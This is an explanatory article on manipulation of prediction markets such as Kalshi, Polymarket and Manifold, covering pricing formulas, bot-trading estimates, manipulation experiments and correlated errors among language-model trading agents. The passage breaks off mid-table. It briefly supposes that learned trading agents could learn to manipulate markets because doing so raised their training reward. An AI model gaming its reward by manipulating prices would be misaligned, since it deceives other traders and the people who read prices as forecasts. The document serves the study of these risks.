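# Manipulation of prediction markets by AI trading agents

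## Prediction markets where people and software agents trade

A prediction market is a market in contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. Because the payment is fixed, people can read the price as a probability. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) dates organised election betting in New York to the 1880s. The two leading venues today are Kalshi, an exchange regulated by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, and Polymarket, which settles its contracts on a public blockchain. Manifold is a smaller site where users bet in its own currency, mana. All three are hybrid markets, in which people and software agents trade the same contracts. Most of the theory and experiments on manipulating prediction markets were designed with human traders in mind. They rely on assumptions about how traders learn, disagree and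 seek profit, which may not hold for a program whose behaviour comes from training.

Trading on prediction markets has grown quickly. Radde (2026), in *Prediction markets' trading volume doubled between May and July*, puts the combined monthly volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at $0.8 billion in July 2024, $26 billion in May 2026 and $53 billion in July 2026. Gouker (2026), in *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*, gives about $142 billion for Kalshi alone in the third quarter of 2026, of which some $68 billion involved parlays, bets that pay only if several events all come true. These figures depend on how volume is counted. Armani (2026) explains in *Faster, Shorter, More Automated* that Polymarket's standard figure counts every share as a dollar whatever its price, so $10 spent on shares at 50 cents adds $20. *Market Attention and Information Quality in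 On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) instead counts the money that changed hands, using the same rule for several venues. By that measure, Polymarket had $28.4 billion of trading from January 2024 to March 2026, and Kalshi had $24.4 billion.

### The contract and its price

A typical contract is based on a yes/no question. A Yes share pays $1 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, and a No share does the reverse. Together, the two shares always pay $1, so when a Yes share costs 60 cents, a No share costs about 40.

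Suppose a Yes share costs 60 cents and a No share costs 40. A trader who thinks the event has a 70% chance expects to gain 10 cents on average by buying Yes. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% expects the same gain from buying No. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) prove in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that even a risk-averse trader buys some Yes when the price of Yes is below the probability they assign to the event, and some No when it is above. The price moves until demand for Yes matches demand for No.

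The market price balances the money staked on each side, so it need not equal the average opinion. Suppose traders have equal budgets and each stakes everything on the side they favour. If 70% of them put the chance at 0.75 and the rest put it at 0.20, the price settles at 0.70, while the average belief is 0.585. With more cautious traders, the price can equal the average belief weighted by each trader's dollars, the benchmark Crane and Strumpf use. In both cases, traders with more money have more influence on the price.

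Prediction market prices have a decent record as forecasts. Crane and Strumpf scored eight forecasters of the 2024 US presidential race by the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and result, where lower is better. The four markets without a tight cap on stakes scored between 0.166 and 0.185, and the three poll-based models between 0.241 and 0.252. This is one election scored day after day, so any forecaster who leaned towards Trump throughout would look good. Thinly traded markets are more of a concern. In 24 contests for the House of Representatives, where Kalshi's contracts drew under $250,000 in total, Kalshi scored 0.241, worse than the 0.192 scored by the polling site FiveThirtyEight.

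In the same data, which Kalshi supplied, traders with more than 100 trades made 93% of the volume, and the direction of their bets was unrelated to the politics of their home area. This indicates that a small, active group does most of the pricing, so it matters whether its members are people or software agents.

### Order books and automated market makers

Kalshi and Polymarket both use an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell that the exchange matches. If the cheapest offers to sell are 200 Yes shares at 61 cents and 300 at 63 cents, an order to buy 400 shares takes all 200 at 61 cents and 200 of those at 63. The order costs $248 and raises the lowest asking price to 63 cents. How far an order moves the price depends on the offers others have posted, which they can withdraw at any moment.

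An automated market maker is a formula that always quotes a price and takes the other side of every trade. It solves the problem of the empty market, where a trader with something to contribute finds nobody to trade with. The best-known formula is the logarithmic market scoring rule, or LMSR, which the economist Robin Hanson introduced. It keeps a running count q_i of the shares sold on each outcome i and computes

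C(q) = b log Σ exp(q_i/b)

where log is the natural logarithm and b is a liquidity parameter that the market's organiser chooses. A trader whose purchase changes the counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The price of the next sliver of a share in outcome i is

p_i = exp(q_i/b) / Σ exp(q_j/b)

and these prices always add up to 1. (Chakravorti, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial prediction markets present a novel opportunity for human-AI collaboration*, run simulated markets on the same rule and write β for 1/b.)

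In a new yes/no market with b = 100, both share counts are zero, both prices are 0.50, and C is 100 log 2, or 69.3. To raise the Yes price to 0.70, a trader must bring the ratio of the Yes price to the No price to 0.70/0.30. Under the price formula that ratio equals exp(q_yes/100), so the trader needs 100 log(7/3) = 84.7 Yes shares. Buying them raises C to 100 log(7/3 + 1) = 120.4, and the trader pays the increase, $51.1, or about 60 cents a share. If the event happens, the trader collects $84.7, a profit of $33.6; if not, the trader loses the $51.1. A trader who believes the probability is 0.70 expects to gain $8.2, while one who believes it is 0.50 and only wants to move the price expects to lose $8.7.

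The number of shares and the amount of money needed to move the price are proportional to the parameter b. With b = 1,000, the same move takes 847 shares and costs $511. A larger b also increases the organiser's possible loss, because the market maker can lose up to b log n on a question with n outcomes. For a question with two outcomes, that maximum is $69 when b = 100 and $693 when b = 1,000.

Manifold uses a different formula, the constant-product rule. The market maker holds a pool of y Yes shares and n No shares and quotes n/(n + y) as the price of Yes. A trader who spends x on Yes adds x shares of each kind to the pool and takes out enough Yes shares to restore the product of the two holdings. From a pool of 100 and 100, moving the price to 0.70 costs 52.8 and yields 87.3 shares, close to the LMSR with b = 100. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) notes that Manifold's users can also post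 limit orders, which wait until another order fills them, so the site is partly an order book. Aldridge (2026) recounts in *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* that Polymarket replaced its automated market maker with an order book.

When a formula sets the price, a manipulator can calculate in advance what moving the price will cost. In an order book, that cost depends on the other traders, many of which are now programs.

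### Kinds of bot

Fixed-rule programs follow instructions written in advance. Many do arbitrage, which means buying and selling the same thing at different prices and takes no skill at forecasting. If Yes costs 48 cents and No costs 49, a program can buy both for 97 cents and collect $1 when the market settles, a profit of 3 cents before fees. Chepkova (2026), in *Prediction Markets Are Turning Into a Bot Playground*, describes other programs that exploit price gaps between Polymarket and Kalshi, logical mismatches between related contracts, and short-term Bitcoin contracts whose prices lag a moment behind the cryptocurrency exchanges. One wallet reportedly turned $300 into more than $400,000 within a month by trading on such lags.

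Fixed-rule programs are also commonly used for market making. The program posts offers to buy and sell at the same time and makes money from the difference between the two prices. *Who Aggregates Information?* (2026) classed 451 of 15,134 accounts as market makers in one day of Polymarket-style five-minute Bitcoin markets. They accounted for 24.9% of the volume and made $29,000 after fees.

A reinforcement learner develops its strategy by trying actions, receiving a reward such as profit, and shifting towards whatever earned more. A language-model agent uses a general-purpose model to read the question, the news and its account balance, and then calls tools that place orders. Both are learned agents, meaning their behaviour comes from training. A fixed-rule program manipulates a market only if its author wrote it to do so, but a learned agent could learn to manipulate without anyone asking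 it to, because manipulation raised its reward during training.

Learned agents also involve more parties. The developer trains the model, and the operator, who may not know the developer, runs the agent and takes its gains and losses. Chepkova mentions Polystrat, which its makers offer as an autonomous AI agent that trades on Polymarket around the clock for its user.

Published tests don't clearly show how well such agents trade. *PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) replayed the order books of four Kalshi events from January 2026 and gave each trader $1,000 per event. A fixed rule that bets on prices returning to their recent average made $67 in total, nearly all of it on one Bitcoin event. A language-model agent lost $111, and a program trading at random lost $5. The agent used gpt-4.1-nano, which was small even when new and is far behind the models available to operators in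 late 2026, so its losses are little evidence of how current agents would perform. A replay also can't show how other traders would react to an agent's trades, which is what matters most for manipulation.

### How much of the trading bots do

Nobody knows exactly how many Polymarket accounts are bots. Polymarket does not label accounts as bots or people, as 0xinsider's *880 Bots, 9,702 Humans* notes, so every count is inferred from how accounts behave.

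*How much of Polymarket is bots?* (2026), by the data vendor Bitquery, is the most careful recent estimate of automated trading on Polymarket. It covers 1.65 billion trades between September 2025 and August 2026. A wallet counted as machine-run if, in some month, it placed orders in all 24 hours of at least one day and typically waited less than a minute between orders. About 0.5% of wallets (12,685 of 2.35 million) met this test. They made 63% of the trades but accounted for only 28% of the money traded. Over the year, the share of money traded with a machine on at least one side rose from about a quarter to almost half.

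Estimates of bot activity depend on how bots are identified. When Bitquery used the times at which orders were filled instead of when they were placed, its estimate of bots' share of the money rose from 28% to 44%, though some of the wallets it counted as bots may belong to people whose large orders filled while they slept. A Bloomberg analysis, summarised in BeInCrypto's *100,000 Polymarket Accounts Booked Four-Figure Losses Since 2025, Bloomberg Finds*, attributed 75% of volume to bots, which made up 5% of wallets. A simple cut-off by number of trades would be looser still. In Pew Research Center's *What we know about the typical Polymarket user*, 11% of sampled accounts made at least 1,000 trades in six weeks, but that is only about 24 a day, which a keen person could manage on a phone.

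The counts do consistently show that bots account for a larger share of trading in contracts that settle soon. Armani found that bots accounted for 55% to 62% of the volume in five- and fifteen-minute cryptocurrency markets in early 2026, and 31% in those lasting four hours or more. Bitquery puts their share of the money traded at 55% when less than 15 minutes remain and 16% when more than a week remains. The election and policy questions that people consult for forecasts mostly take longer to settle, and the bot share is lowest in such markets.

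Bots do not make money overall. Chepkova reports that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable wallets were bots, but a list of top winners leaves out the losers. Across markets that opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026, Bitquery found that wallets run by bots lost $473,000 before fees while everyone else gained $772,000. Bots are therefore not necessarily well-informed traders.

No comparable outside count exists for Kalshi because its public trade data carry no user identifier. Using the exchange's own records, Crane and Strumpf found that traders with more than 5,000 trades made 79% of the volume in its 2024 election markets. That many trades in about a month suggests software, but the 79% figure measures how concentrated trading was rather than how much was automated. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) reports that the top 1% of wallets on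 Polymarket account for 79.2% of the money. That is far more than the 28% Bitquery could tie to machines, so many large accounts do not trade like bots.

Manifold is the most open of the three. Its documentation for programmers explicitly permits bots, and its user records have an optional field that marks an account as a bot. Rasooly and Rozzi say bots do a large portion of the trading there.

Timing can reveal that a wallet is automated, but not whether a fixed rule, a reinforcement learner or a language model chooses its trades. This limitation affects all these figures, and the share of learned agents, which would matter most here, is missing for every platform.

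### Markets designed as hybrids

The mixture of people and programs on the big platforms was unplanned, but some researchers have created mixed markets deliberately, hoping that the two make different mistakes. In 2011 Yiftach Nagar and Thomas Malone had people and neural-network agents trade on whether the next play in an American football game would be a run or a pass, and the mixed markets forecast better than people or agents alone. *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections* (2021) proposed a bot that trades on a statistical model's forecast, with a budget and some aversion to risk, so that people could bet against the model.

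The longest line of work tries to predict whether other researchers who repeat a published study will get the same result. *A prototype hybrid prediction market for estimating replicability of published work* (2023) compared 12 markets with and without people. The average gap between final price and outcome was 0.497 with people and 0.552 without, compared with 0.500 for a price fixed at 0.50.

Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues then ran a larger test in April 2023, with markets for 30 findings in six fields whose replication results were not yet public (*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, 2026). They trained the agents on 402 earlier replications, describing each paper by 41 features such as its statistics and its authors' records. Each agent was tied to one training paper and bought only when a new paper was similar enough to it. An agent could buy either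 "will replicate" or "will not replicate", but never both. After each round of training, a genetic algorithm kept and mutated the agents that had made a profit. The agents were neither reinforcement learners nor language models.

The markets used the LMSR and ran for 12 hours. Researchers from each field had $25 to invest per market and the agents $500 each, and every trade was for a single share. In three fields the team also ran markets without agents. The table gives the average errors, starting with the field where adding people to the agents helped most:

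| Field | Hybrid | Agents only | Change from adding people | People only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political science | 0.386 | 0.480 | −0.094 | – |
| Sociology | 0.424 | 0.472 | −0.048 | 0.536 |
| Economics | 0.411 | 0.452 | −0.041 | 0.414 |
| Psychology | 0.523 | 0.528 | −0.005 | 0.378 |
| Education | 0.488 | 0.458 | +0.030 | – |
| Marketing | 0.490 | 0.430 | +0.060 | – |

Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that hybrid markets match or beat agents alone, except in marketing and education. These errors support that conclusion, but the agents alone predicted poorly. They priced every finding between 0.61 and 0.76, in effect predicting that all 30 would replicate, when 17 did. Their error was 0.470, close to the 0.477 that a constant price of 0.67 would have given.

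Hybrid markets had a slightly higher average error than people-only markets on the 15 findings that went through all three kinds of market. The error was 0.443 for people, 0.453 for hybrids and 0.484 for agents. One sociology entry looks like a misprint, because it lists a people-only price of 0.23 with the prediction "replicated". If the price should be 0.77, the people's error drops to 0.407. Fifteen findings are too few to settle much either way, but there is no evidence here that adding these agents improved on the researchers' own judgement.

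The experiment provides little evidence about manipulation. Nobody in it had a stake outside the market, the single-share rule kept anyone from moving the price with one large order, and the agents could only buy. None of these conditions holds on Polymarket or Kalshi.

### Four ways to corrupt a market

Traders can move the price away from what they believe in order to profit elsewhere or later. They can also fake volume by buying and selling without really changing their position, a pattern that Columbia University researchers found in 14% of Polymarket's wallets, according to Fortune (2025). Traders can misuse private information, and the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Classifying Insider Trading Risk* (2026) identifies 152 suspicious wallets in markets on military events that may have been used this way. Finally, traders can change the outcome by influencing the event or the data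 that settle the contract, which is the subject of *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026).

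## Why other traders are expected to undo manipulation

Price manipulation is moving a price away from what you believe it should be. A manipulator might want to generate a flattering headline for a candidate, influence a decision by someone who consults the price, or profit on a related contract. Many economists expect such attempts to fail quickly, because anyone who knows the price is wrong can profit by trading against it, which pushes it back.

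### Telling manipulation from other trades

In *Manipulating Political Stock Markets*, Rhode and Strumpf (2006) define a speculative attack as a trade that is not based on information about the event and aims to change the price. They call it manipulation only if it succeeds. Most other writers also use "manipulation" for failed attempts.

Some innocent trades look like manipulation on a price chart. A trader who is wrong pushes the price away from the truth, but towards their own belief. A hedger knowingly accepts a poor price in exchange for insurance. For example, an importer who would suffer under a candidate's tariffs might buy Yes at 62 cents despite thinking the candidate has a 60% chance of winning, because the contract pays out when the business needs the money. The purchase may raise the price, but the importer would rather it didn't, since that makes the insurance more expensive.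 Rhode and Strumpf point out that a hedger should therefore spread the bets over several markets to get the lowest price. A trader who buys or sells fast enough to move the price sharply is probably trying to move it.

A very large sincere bet is harder to classify. In 2024 a French trader who called himself Théo bet more than $30 million on Donald Trump through four Polymarket accounts. The bets lifted Trump's odds on the site, according to a Wall Street Journal interview republished by To Vima. "My intent is just making money," he said (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024). Polymarket investigated and concluded that he was acting on "personal views of the election", according to Fortune (2024). Neither statement is strong evidence, because a manipulator would also deny manipulating the market and Polymarket had a reputation to protect.

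The Blaze, relaying the Wall Street Journal's reporting, says Théo put Trump's chance of winning above 90% and commissioned a survey on the "neighbour effect", which asks people how they expect their neighbours to vote. If that is right, his bets were not manipulation, whatever their size, because buying below 90 cents moved the price towards his own estimate. His use of four accounts is consistent with either sincere betting or manipulation, because splitting a stake hides its size from sellers and also makes one buyer look like several.

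Théo's winnings don't prove he was sincere either, since a manipulator who happens to back the winner also gets paid. Estimates of his profit ranged from about $40 million in Fortune (2024) to as much as $85 million in The Daily Beast. Apart from fees, that money came from traders on the other side, including any who bet against him because they thought he was a manipulator.

A trader's motive is rarely clear from trading records alone. Rothschild and Sethi (2016), in *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure*, sorted the accounts in an election market into six groups by how they traded. One group always backed the same candidate, and it could include sincere believers, hedgers and manipulators.

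### Hanson and Oprea's argument

Robin Hanson, the inventor of the LMSR, and the economist Ryan Oprea argue in *A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (2009) that the presence of a manipulator can even make prices more accurate.

The argument starts from a model that the economist Albert Kyle published in 1985. In the model, one trader knows what the contract is worth, and noise traders buy and sell for reasons unrelated to its value. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price to its best estimate of the contract's value given that total, so it can't tell the informed trader's order from the noise. If the noise orders double in size, the informed trader doubles their own order and the market maker moves the price half as far for each share. The price ends up exactly as accurate as before, but the informed trader's profit doubles.

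Hanson and Oprea model a market with a manipulator who trades for profit but also has a target price, and who is worse off by the square of the distance between that target and the actual price. The other traders don't know the target, but they know its average and can discount it, so the average target has no effect on the price. The unpredictable part of the target acts like extra noise and raises the profit from being informed. An earlier version, *Manipulators Increase Information Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2004), also lets traders decide how much effort to put into finding information. Higher profits lead them to put in more effort, which makes the price more accurate.

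This only works if the manipulator loses money on average. In the earlier LMSR example with b = 100, a manipulator who pushes the price from 0.50 to 0.70 loses $8.7 on average if the true probability is 0.50. The manipulator buys 84.7 Yes shares, and another trader can return the price to 0.50 by buying the same number of No shares. That trader pays $33.6 for shares worth $42.4 on average, so the expected gain is $8.7, exactly the manipulator's expected loss. The market maker breaks even because it has sold 84.7 shares of each kind for a total of $84.7.

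If no other trader corrects the price, the manipulator may lose nothing except fees. The LMSR pays the same amount for reversing a trade as it charged for making it, so a manipulator who finds the price still at 0.70 an hour later can sell everything back for the $51.1 it cost.

Other traders also have to know that someone may be manipulating the price. Suppose the price jumps from 0.50 to 0.70, and they think the buyer is equally likely to be a manipulator, in which case the true probability is 0.50, or an informed trader, in which case it is 0.70. Their best estimate is 0.60, so they push the price back only halfway. That leaves it ten points too high if the buyer was a manipulator and ten points too low if the buyer was informed. Hanson argues in *Rah Price Manipulators*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that a particular manipulative trade can move the price, but that the price is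 not misleading when averaged over everything the buyer might have known or wanted. He adds that this result is not an absolute guarantee.

The same suspicion makes real information less useful. Chen, Gao and colleagues analysed markets where traders are unsure whether another trader has an outside incentive to mislead. If the possible incentive is large enough, traders stop trusting one another and their trades no longer reveal everything they know. Hanson and Oprea's argument relies on traders looking for more information, which the traders in this analysis can't do.

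The reward must therefore be worth the effort of becoming informed. When the true probability is p and the price is m, correcting an LMSR price earns, on average,

b [p log(p/m) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − m))]

With b = 100 and p = 0.50, the reward for correcting the price is $0.50 if the manipulator has pushed it to 0.55, $2.0 at 0.60, $8.7 at 0.70 and $51 at 0.90. The reward grows roughly with the square of the distortion, so small distortions are much safer for a manipulator than large ones. Nobody would spend an hour researching a question to earn 50 cents. With b = 1,000, every reward is ten times larger, so correcting even the five-point distortion earns $5.

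Finally, the correctors need money and information of their own. The 2004 version of the model assumes that traders don't mind risk, so they bet as much as the opportunity justifies. Real traders have limited budgets and dislike large losses. In the example, the corrector would lose the whole $33.6 if the event happened. Several cautious traders can share that risk, but only if they don't all make the same mistake about the event.

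### Laboratory markets

In 2006 Hanson, Oprea and the economist David Porter published a laboratory test in which some traders had an extra incentive to raise the price. Those traders bid higher, but the others compensated by changing the prices they would accept, and the market price stayed as accurate as before.

Oprea, Porter and colleagues, in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, added outsiders who had to forecast an asset's value from its price alone. This is closer to the usual worry about prediction markets, because manipulators often want to mislead people who read the price rather than other traders. Some traders, whose rewards depended on the outsiders' forecasts, tried to manipulate the price, but the forecasts were no less accurate on average.

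Deck, Lin and Porter (2011), in *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets*, got the opposite result. Well-funded manipulators who cared only about misleading the forecasters could make the price useless as a guide. The design favoured the manipulators, but a campaign or a company with billions at stake on a policy could be similarly well funded and willing to lose money. Porter worked on all three experiments, so the results are unlikely to differ because rival laboratories had different outlooks. They seem to depend on how much money the manipulators have compared with everyone else.

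### Racetracks and elections

Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, placed large bets on horses and cancelled them before the race. The bets were $500 at a large track and $1,000 at a smaller one (working paper, Camerer 1996). He compared each horse with a similar one in the same position that he had not bet on. The bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero.

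In the 1996 version of his paper, Camerer concluded that bettors had not mistaken his bets for information. In the 1998 version, he thought that some had and others hadn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out. The second explanation is less reassuring, because the reactions might not cancel out in a different group of bettors. Racetracks are also an easy test of whether a market resists manipulation. Payouts depend on the total staked on each horse, so bettors with inside information wait until the last minute, and others have less reason to mistake an early bet for an informed one.

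Rhode and Strumpf studied election markets, starting with two attacks on George W. Bush's re-election contract on the TradeSports exchange in 2004. On 15 October, a single investor's sales drove the price from 54 to 10 within three minutes. Three minutes after the selling ended, the change was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. In the other attack, on 13 September, the price fell 13 points over 14 minutes and took about another 45 minutes to recover. The smaller, slower drop lasted longer, but two cases can't establish a pattern.

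The October attack may still have been worth it if the investor wanted attention, even though the price recovered in minutes. It cost about $20,000 and was covered by the Wall Street Journal and Time, while a full-page advertisement in the Journal would have cost $200,000.

Rhode and Strumpf searched newspapers for accusations of manipulation in the New York betting markets of 1880 to 1944 and found 19 that alleged a real attempt to move the odds. In presidential races, the Democrat's price rose by about 12 points around an alleged manipulation attempt by Democrats and fell back sharply on the second day. When they included races for governor and mayor, prices were still above their earlier range five days later, which suggests that smaller markets recovered more slowly. But these are only accusations, and genuine news may have caused some of the price moves.

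Their experiment on the Iowa Electronic Markets in 2000 avoids this problem because one of them made the trades himself. He placed 11 sets of bets on the presidential race, about ten days apart, and used a digit of the previous day's Dow Jones index to choose which party to back. The bets totaled $3,116, about 2% of all trading in those markets. On average, they raised prices by 4% within half an hour. Half of that increase was gone after two hours, and all of it within twelve.

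Iowa ran two linked markets, one on who would win the popular vote and one on the vote shares. Bets placed in only one market barely moved the other, so traders apparently didn't take them for news. When the bets went into both, the effect lasted about a day. Rhode and Strumpf had expected this, since someone with real inside information would buy in both. A manipulator who imitates an informed trader well therefore keeps the price wrong for longer.

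### A field experiment on 817 markets

Rasooly and Rozzi ran a much larger test on Manifold between December 2023 and April 2024. They randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought Yes in the first group until each price had risen five percentage points, bought No in the second until each price had fallen five points, and left the third alone. This put the first two groups ten points further apart than they would otherwise have been.

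The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60. Other traders had undone a quarter of the shock in the first week and less than half in two months. This contradicts the older view that manipulation disappears after a brief transition. With 11 trades, Rhode and Strumpf could easily have missed a lasting shift of a point or two, but a sample of 817 markets is large enough to detect one.

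Prices recovered more fully in some markets than in others. The table shows how much of the original ten-point gap remained after one week. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the feature had no effect.

| Feature of the market | Gap left with the feature | Gap left without it | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the 24 hours before the shock | 4.9 | 8.1 | 0.041 |
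| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 | 7.7 | 0.096 |
| Number of traders at or above the median | 6.7 | 8.3 | 0.056 |
| Number of comments at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.4 | 0.071 |
| Total volume at or above the median | 6.9 | 8.1 | 0.191 |

Only the result for recent trading is statistically significant at the 0.05 level, but all five differences are in the direction theory predicts. Rasooly and Rozzi did not assign these features at random, so something else about busy markets could explain their resistance to manipulation.

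The small rewards for correction may explain much of the persistence. The experiment excluded markets where a five-point move would have cost more than 200 mana, then worth $2 in donations to charity. In a market with a true probability of 50%, reversing a shock that cost 200 mana would earn about 9.5 mana on average, or roughly 10 cents. The average market also had only 27 traders when the shock came. Hanson and Oprea's argument doesn't imply that anyone would do research for 10 cents, so the experiment shows a limit of the argument more than it refutes it.

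Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the test on 110 Manifold markets that used a currency convertible into dollars, with four-point shocks costing $15.72 on average. The results were similar, with other traders undoing 43% of the shock in markets with recent trading, compared with 51% in the main experiment. Real money alone did not lead traders to undo the whole shock, although the sums were still small.

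Nobody has run such an experiment in a market with millions of dollars at stake, where the reward for correcting a five-point error would be far larger. Rasooly and Rozzi nevertheless suspect that the error might last longer there, because correcting it would take more money than cautious traders want to risk, and because an expensive trade looks more likely to come from someone with inside knowledge. They also think their experiment understates the danger, since they made only single trades and a real manipulator could trade repeatedly.

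Rasooly and Rozzi describe Manifold's many bots as programs that try to exploit inefficient prices. The shocks lasted despite these bots, so automated trading is not enough to keep prices accurate. However, the experiment did not record who traded against the shocks or compare markets with many and few bots, and it can't distinguish fixed-rule programs from learned agents. A program that looks for price gaps can only correct a false price if it has another price or forecast to compare it with. This is consistent with prices recovering better on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, a site where people submit forecasts. A language-model agent could make its own forecast at little cost, and even a 10-cent reward might be worth collecting. Whether it corrected the price would then depend on how much weight it gave its own forecast relative to the market's.

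### Learning from the price

Rasooly and Rozzi represent that trust with a learning rate λ between 0 and 1. A trader whose own estimate is π sees a market price p and revises the estimate to

π′ = λp + (1 − λ)π

Suppose the trader's own estimate is 0.50, a manipulator has pushed the price to 0.55, and λ is the weight the trader gives the market price. With λ = 0.2, the trader's estimate rises to 0.51, so buying No still looks attractive. With λ = 0.8, it rises to 0.54, and there is almost nothing to gain from trading. With λ = 1, the trader adopts the manipulated price and has no reason to trade.

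In the simulations, a five-point shock reverted by only about 40% even when λ was zero, because the 11 cautious traders had limited money and would not bet enough to undo it. The price returned closer to its old level when there were more traders. It also did so when traders agreed, since traders who all thought the chance was 0.50 would all bet against a price of 0.55. When λ was 1, the price did not revert at all.

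It makes sense for traders to learn from prices when most trades are informed, because prices then reflect what other traders know. But correcting a false price depends on traders being willing to bet against it, and few will do so if most defer to the price.

### Traders with very deep pockets

*Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Smart, Mark and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which one trader, a "whale", has far more money than the rest. Each run had 100 ordinary traders and lasted 100 steps. The whale always valued the contract at 0.60, which was 0.10 above the expected true value. The price error became noticeable when the whale held about 40% of all the money in the market, making it about 67 times as rich as the average ordinary trader.

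That 40% is not a safety threshold. Smart and colleagues also derive a formula for the price once it settles. Each trader's order is proportional to their budget and to the gap between their valuation and the price, and the price stops moving when the orders add up to zero. If the whale holds a share w of the money,

price error = w × (whale's valuation − true value)

A whale with 40% of the money and a ten-cent bias shifts the price by four cents, and one with 10% of the money and the same bias shifts it by one cent. A whale of any size causes some error, but it is hard to see at first because the simulated price strays from the true value by 7 to 30 cents anyway, depending on the settings. In a close race, a four-cent shift can still change which candidate appears to be ahead.

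The whale in this model acts on a mistaken belief and gains nothing outside the market, so it resembles an overconfident Théo and is not strictly a manipulator. A manipulator with a large outside stake could bet more than any belief would justify. The model also leaves out the entry of new traders, which is the main force in Hanson and Oprea's argument. Well-informed traders made more money when a whale was present, and in a real market that profit might attract others and reduce the whale's share.

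Smart and colleagues then let the ordinary traders move their valuations towards the market price, as in Rasooly and Rozzi's rule. Weak and moderate herding of this kind made little difference to how fast the price recovered. When traders relied on the price alone, recovery was slower and the price swung back and forth.

Herding also affects how large the remaining error is. Adding the learning rate λ to the same balance of orders gives

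price error = w × (whale's valuation − true value) / [w + (1 − w)(1 − λ)]

Let λ be the weight other traders give the market price when forming their beliefs. If a whale has 10% of the money and a ten-cent bias, the price error is 1 cent when λ is 0, 1.8 cents when it is 0.5, and 5.3 cents when it is 0.9. At λ = 1, the whale sets the price alone. A market can therefore be easy to move even when its other traders have large budgets, if those traders take their beliefs from the price. Smart and colleagues suggest limiting order sizes in election markets, but this would not change λ.

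Their simulation also makes manipulation easier to correct. Every ordinary trader receives a new signal of the true value at each step, and the errors in those signals are independent, so they largely cancel out. If the traders all made the same error, they would move the price as a single large trader with their combined budget would.

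## When the correcting traders share one model

Smart and colleagues assumed in their simulation that the traders who correct a false price err independently. Learned agents may not, because a thousand operators can each run an agent on the same language model. If the model misjudges a question, all thousand agents will probably be wrong in the same direction.

### Counting correlated traders

Error correlation, or ρ, is the degree to which traders are wrong on the same questions. It is 0 if one trader's mistakes are no guide to another's, and 1 if all traders make identical mistakes. Suppose each of N traders makes errors with variance σ², and every pair of traders has the same correlation ρ. The error of their average estimate then has variance

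σ² [1 + (N − 1)ρ] / N

With independent errors the variance would be only σ²/N. Dividing σ² by the actual variance gives the effective number of traders, meaning the number of independent traders whose average would be equally accurate:

N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this adjustment to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling, where people from the same town tend to give similar answers.

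Ten agents with ρ = 0.70 count as 10/7.3, or about 1.4 independent traders. If each is typically off by 10 percentage points, the average of ten independent traders would be off by about 3.2 points, but the average of these ten would be off by about 8.5. Adding agents barely helps because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ, so a thousand of them would still count as about 1.4.

The problem is older than language models. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (2025) looks at the models that forecast COVID-19 cases in the United States. Averaging them improved accuracy by 34%, but would have improved it by 97% if the models had been unbiased and independent.

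Shared errors also weaken the incentive to correct a manipulated price. Suppose an event has a 50% chance of happening, but a popular model's estimate is 68%, and a manipulator has pushed the price in an LMSR market with b = 100 to 0.70. A trader who knows the true chance expects to earn about $8.70 by correcting the price. For an agent that relies on the model, the price appears only two points too high, and the expected profit is 9 cents. Adding more agents that use the same model would not push the price below 0.68. A manipulator with access to the model could search in advance for questions where it makes similar errors.

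### Ten copies of Llama

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured ρ in markets where language-model agents traded with one another. The agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta. They answered questions from TruthfulQA, a quiz built around common misconceptions, by choosing between one right and one wrong answer.

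An LMSR with b = 100 priced the two answers, and the agents traded in random order for three rounds. On its turn, an agent saw the current prices, picked an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence exceeded the answer's price, the agent spent a fraction of its wealth equal to the difference, up to 95%. Each agent started with $100 and carried its gains and losses across 50 questions, so more accurate agents gained influence.

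Agents told to bet on the truth had an average ρ of 0.70. Adding more of them did not make the market more accurate. The market was right 67.6% of the time with five agents, 68.0% with ten, 66.0% with twenty and 69.6% with forty, while one agent answering alone was right 70.2% of the time. These differences are within the margin of error. If ten agents were each right 70% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 90% of the time.

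Begin and colleagues also report that the measured N_eff stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, close to the theoretical value. They calculated the measured values by putting each market's ρ into the same formula, so the match is not separate evidence. The flat accuracy is much better evidence that the extra agents added nothing.

The agents in these markets were in effect repeated samples from one model, so ρ partly reflects how consistently the model answers. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more random, from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered ρ from 0.85 to 0.54 with little change in accuracy. At 1.5, ρ fell to 0.21, but accuracy also fell, to 62%. Randomness makes agents disagree without giving them new knowledge, so a low ρ is not valuable in itself.

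### Preference training and mixed families

Developers usually train a chatbot on example answers first, and then on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The second stage is preference training. Begin and colleagues studied a common form of it, direct preference optimisation, by comparing models before and after that stage:

| Model | ρ before | ρ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
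|---|---|---|---|---|
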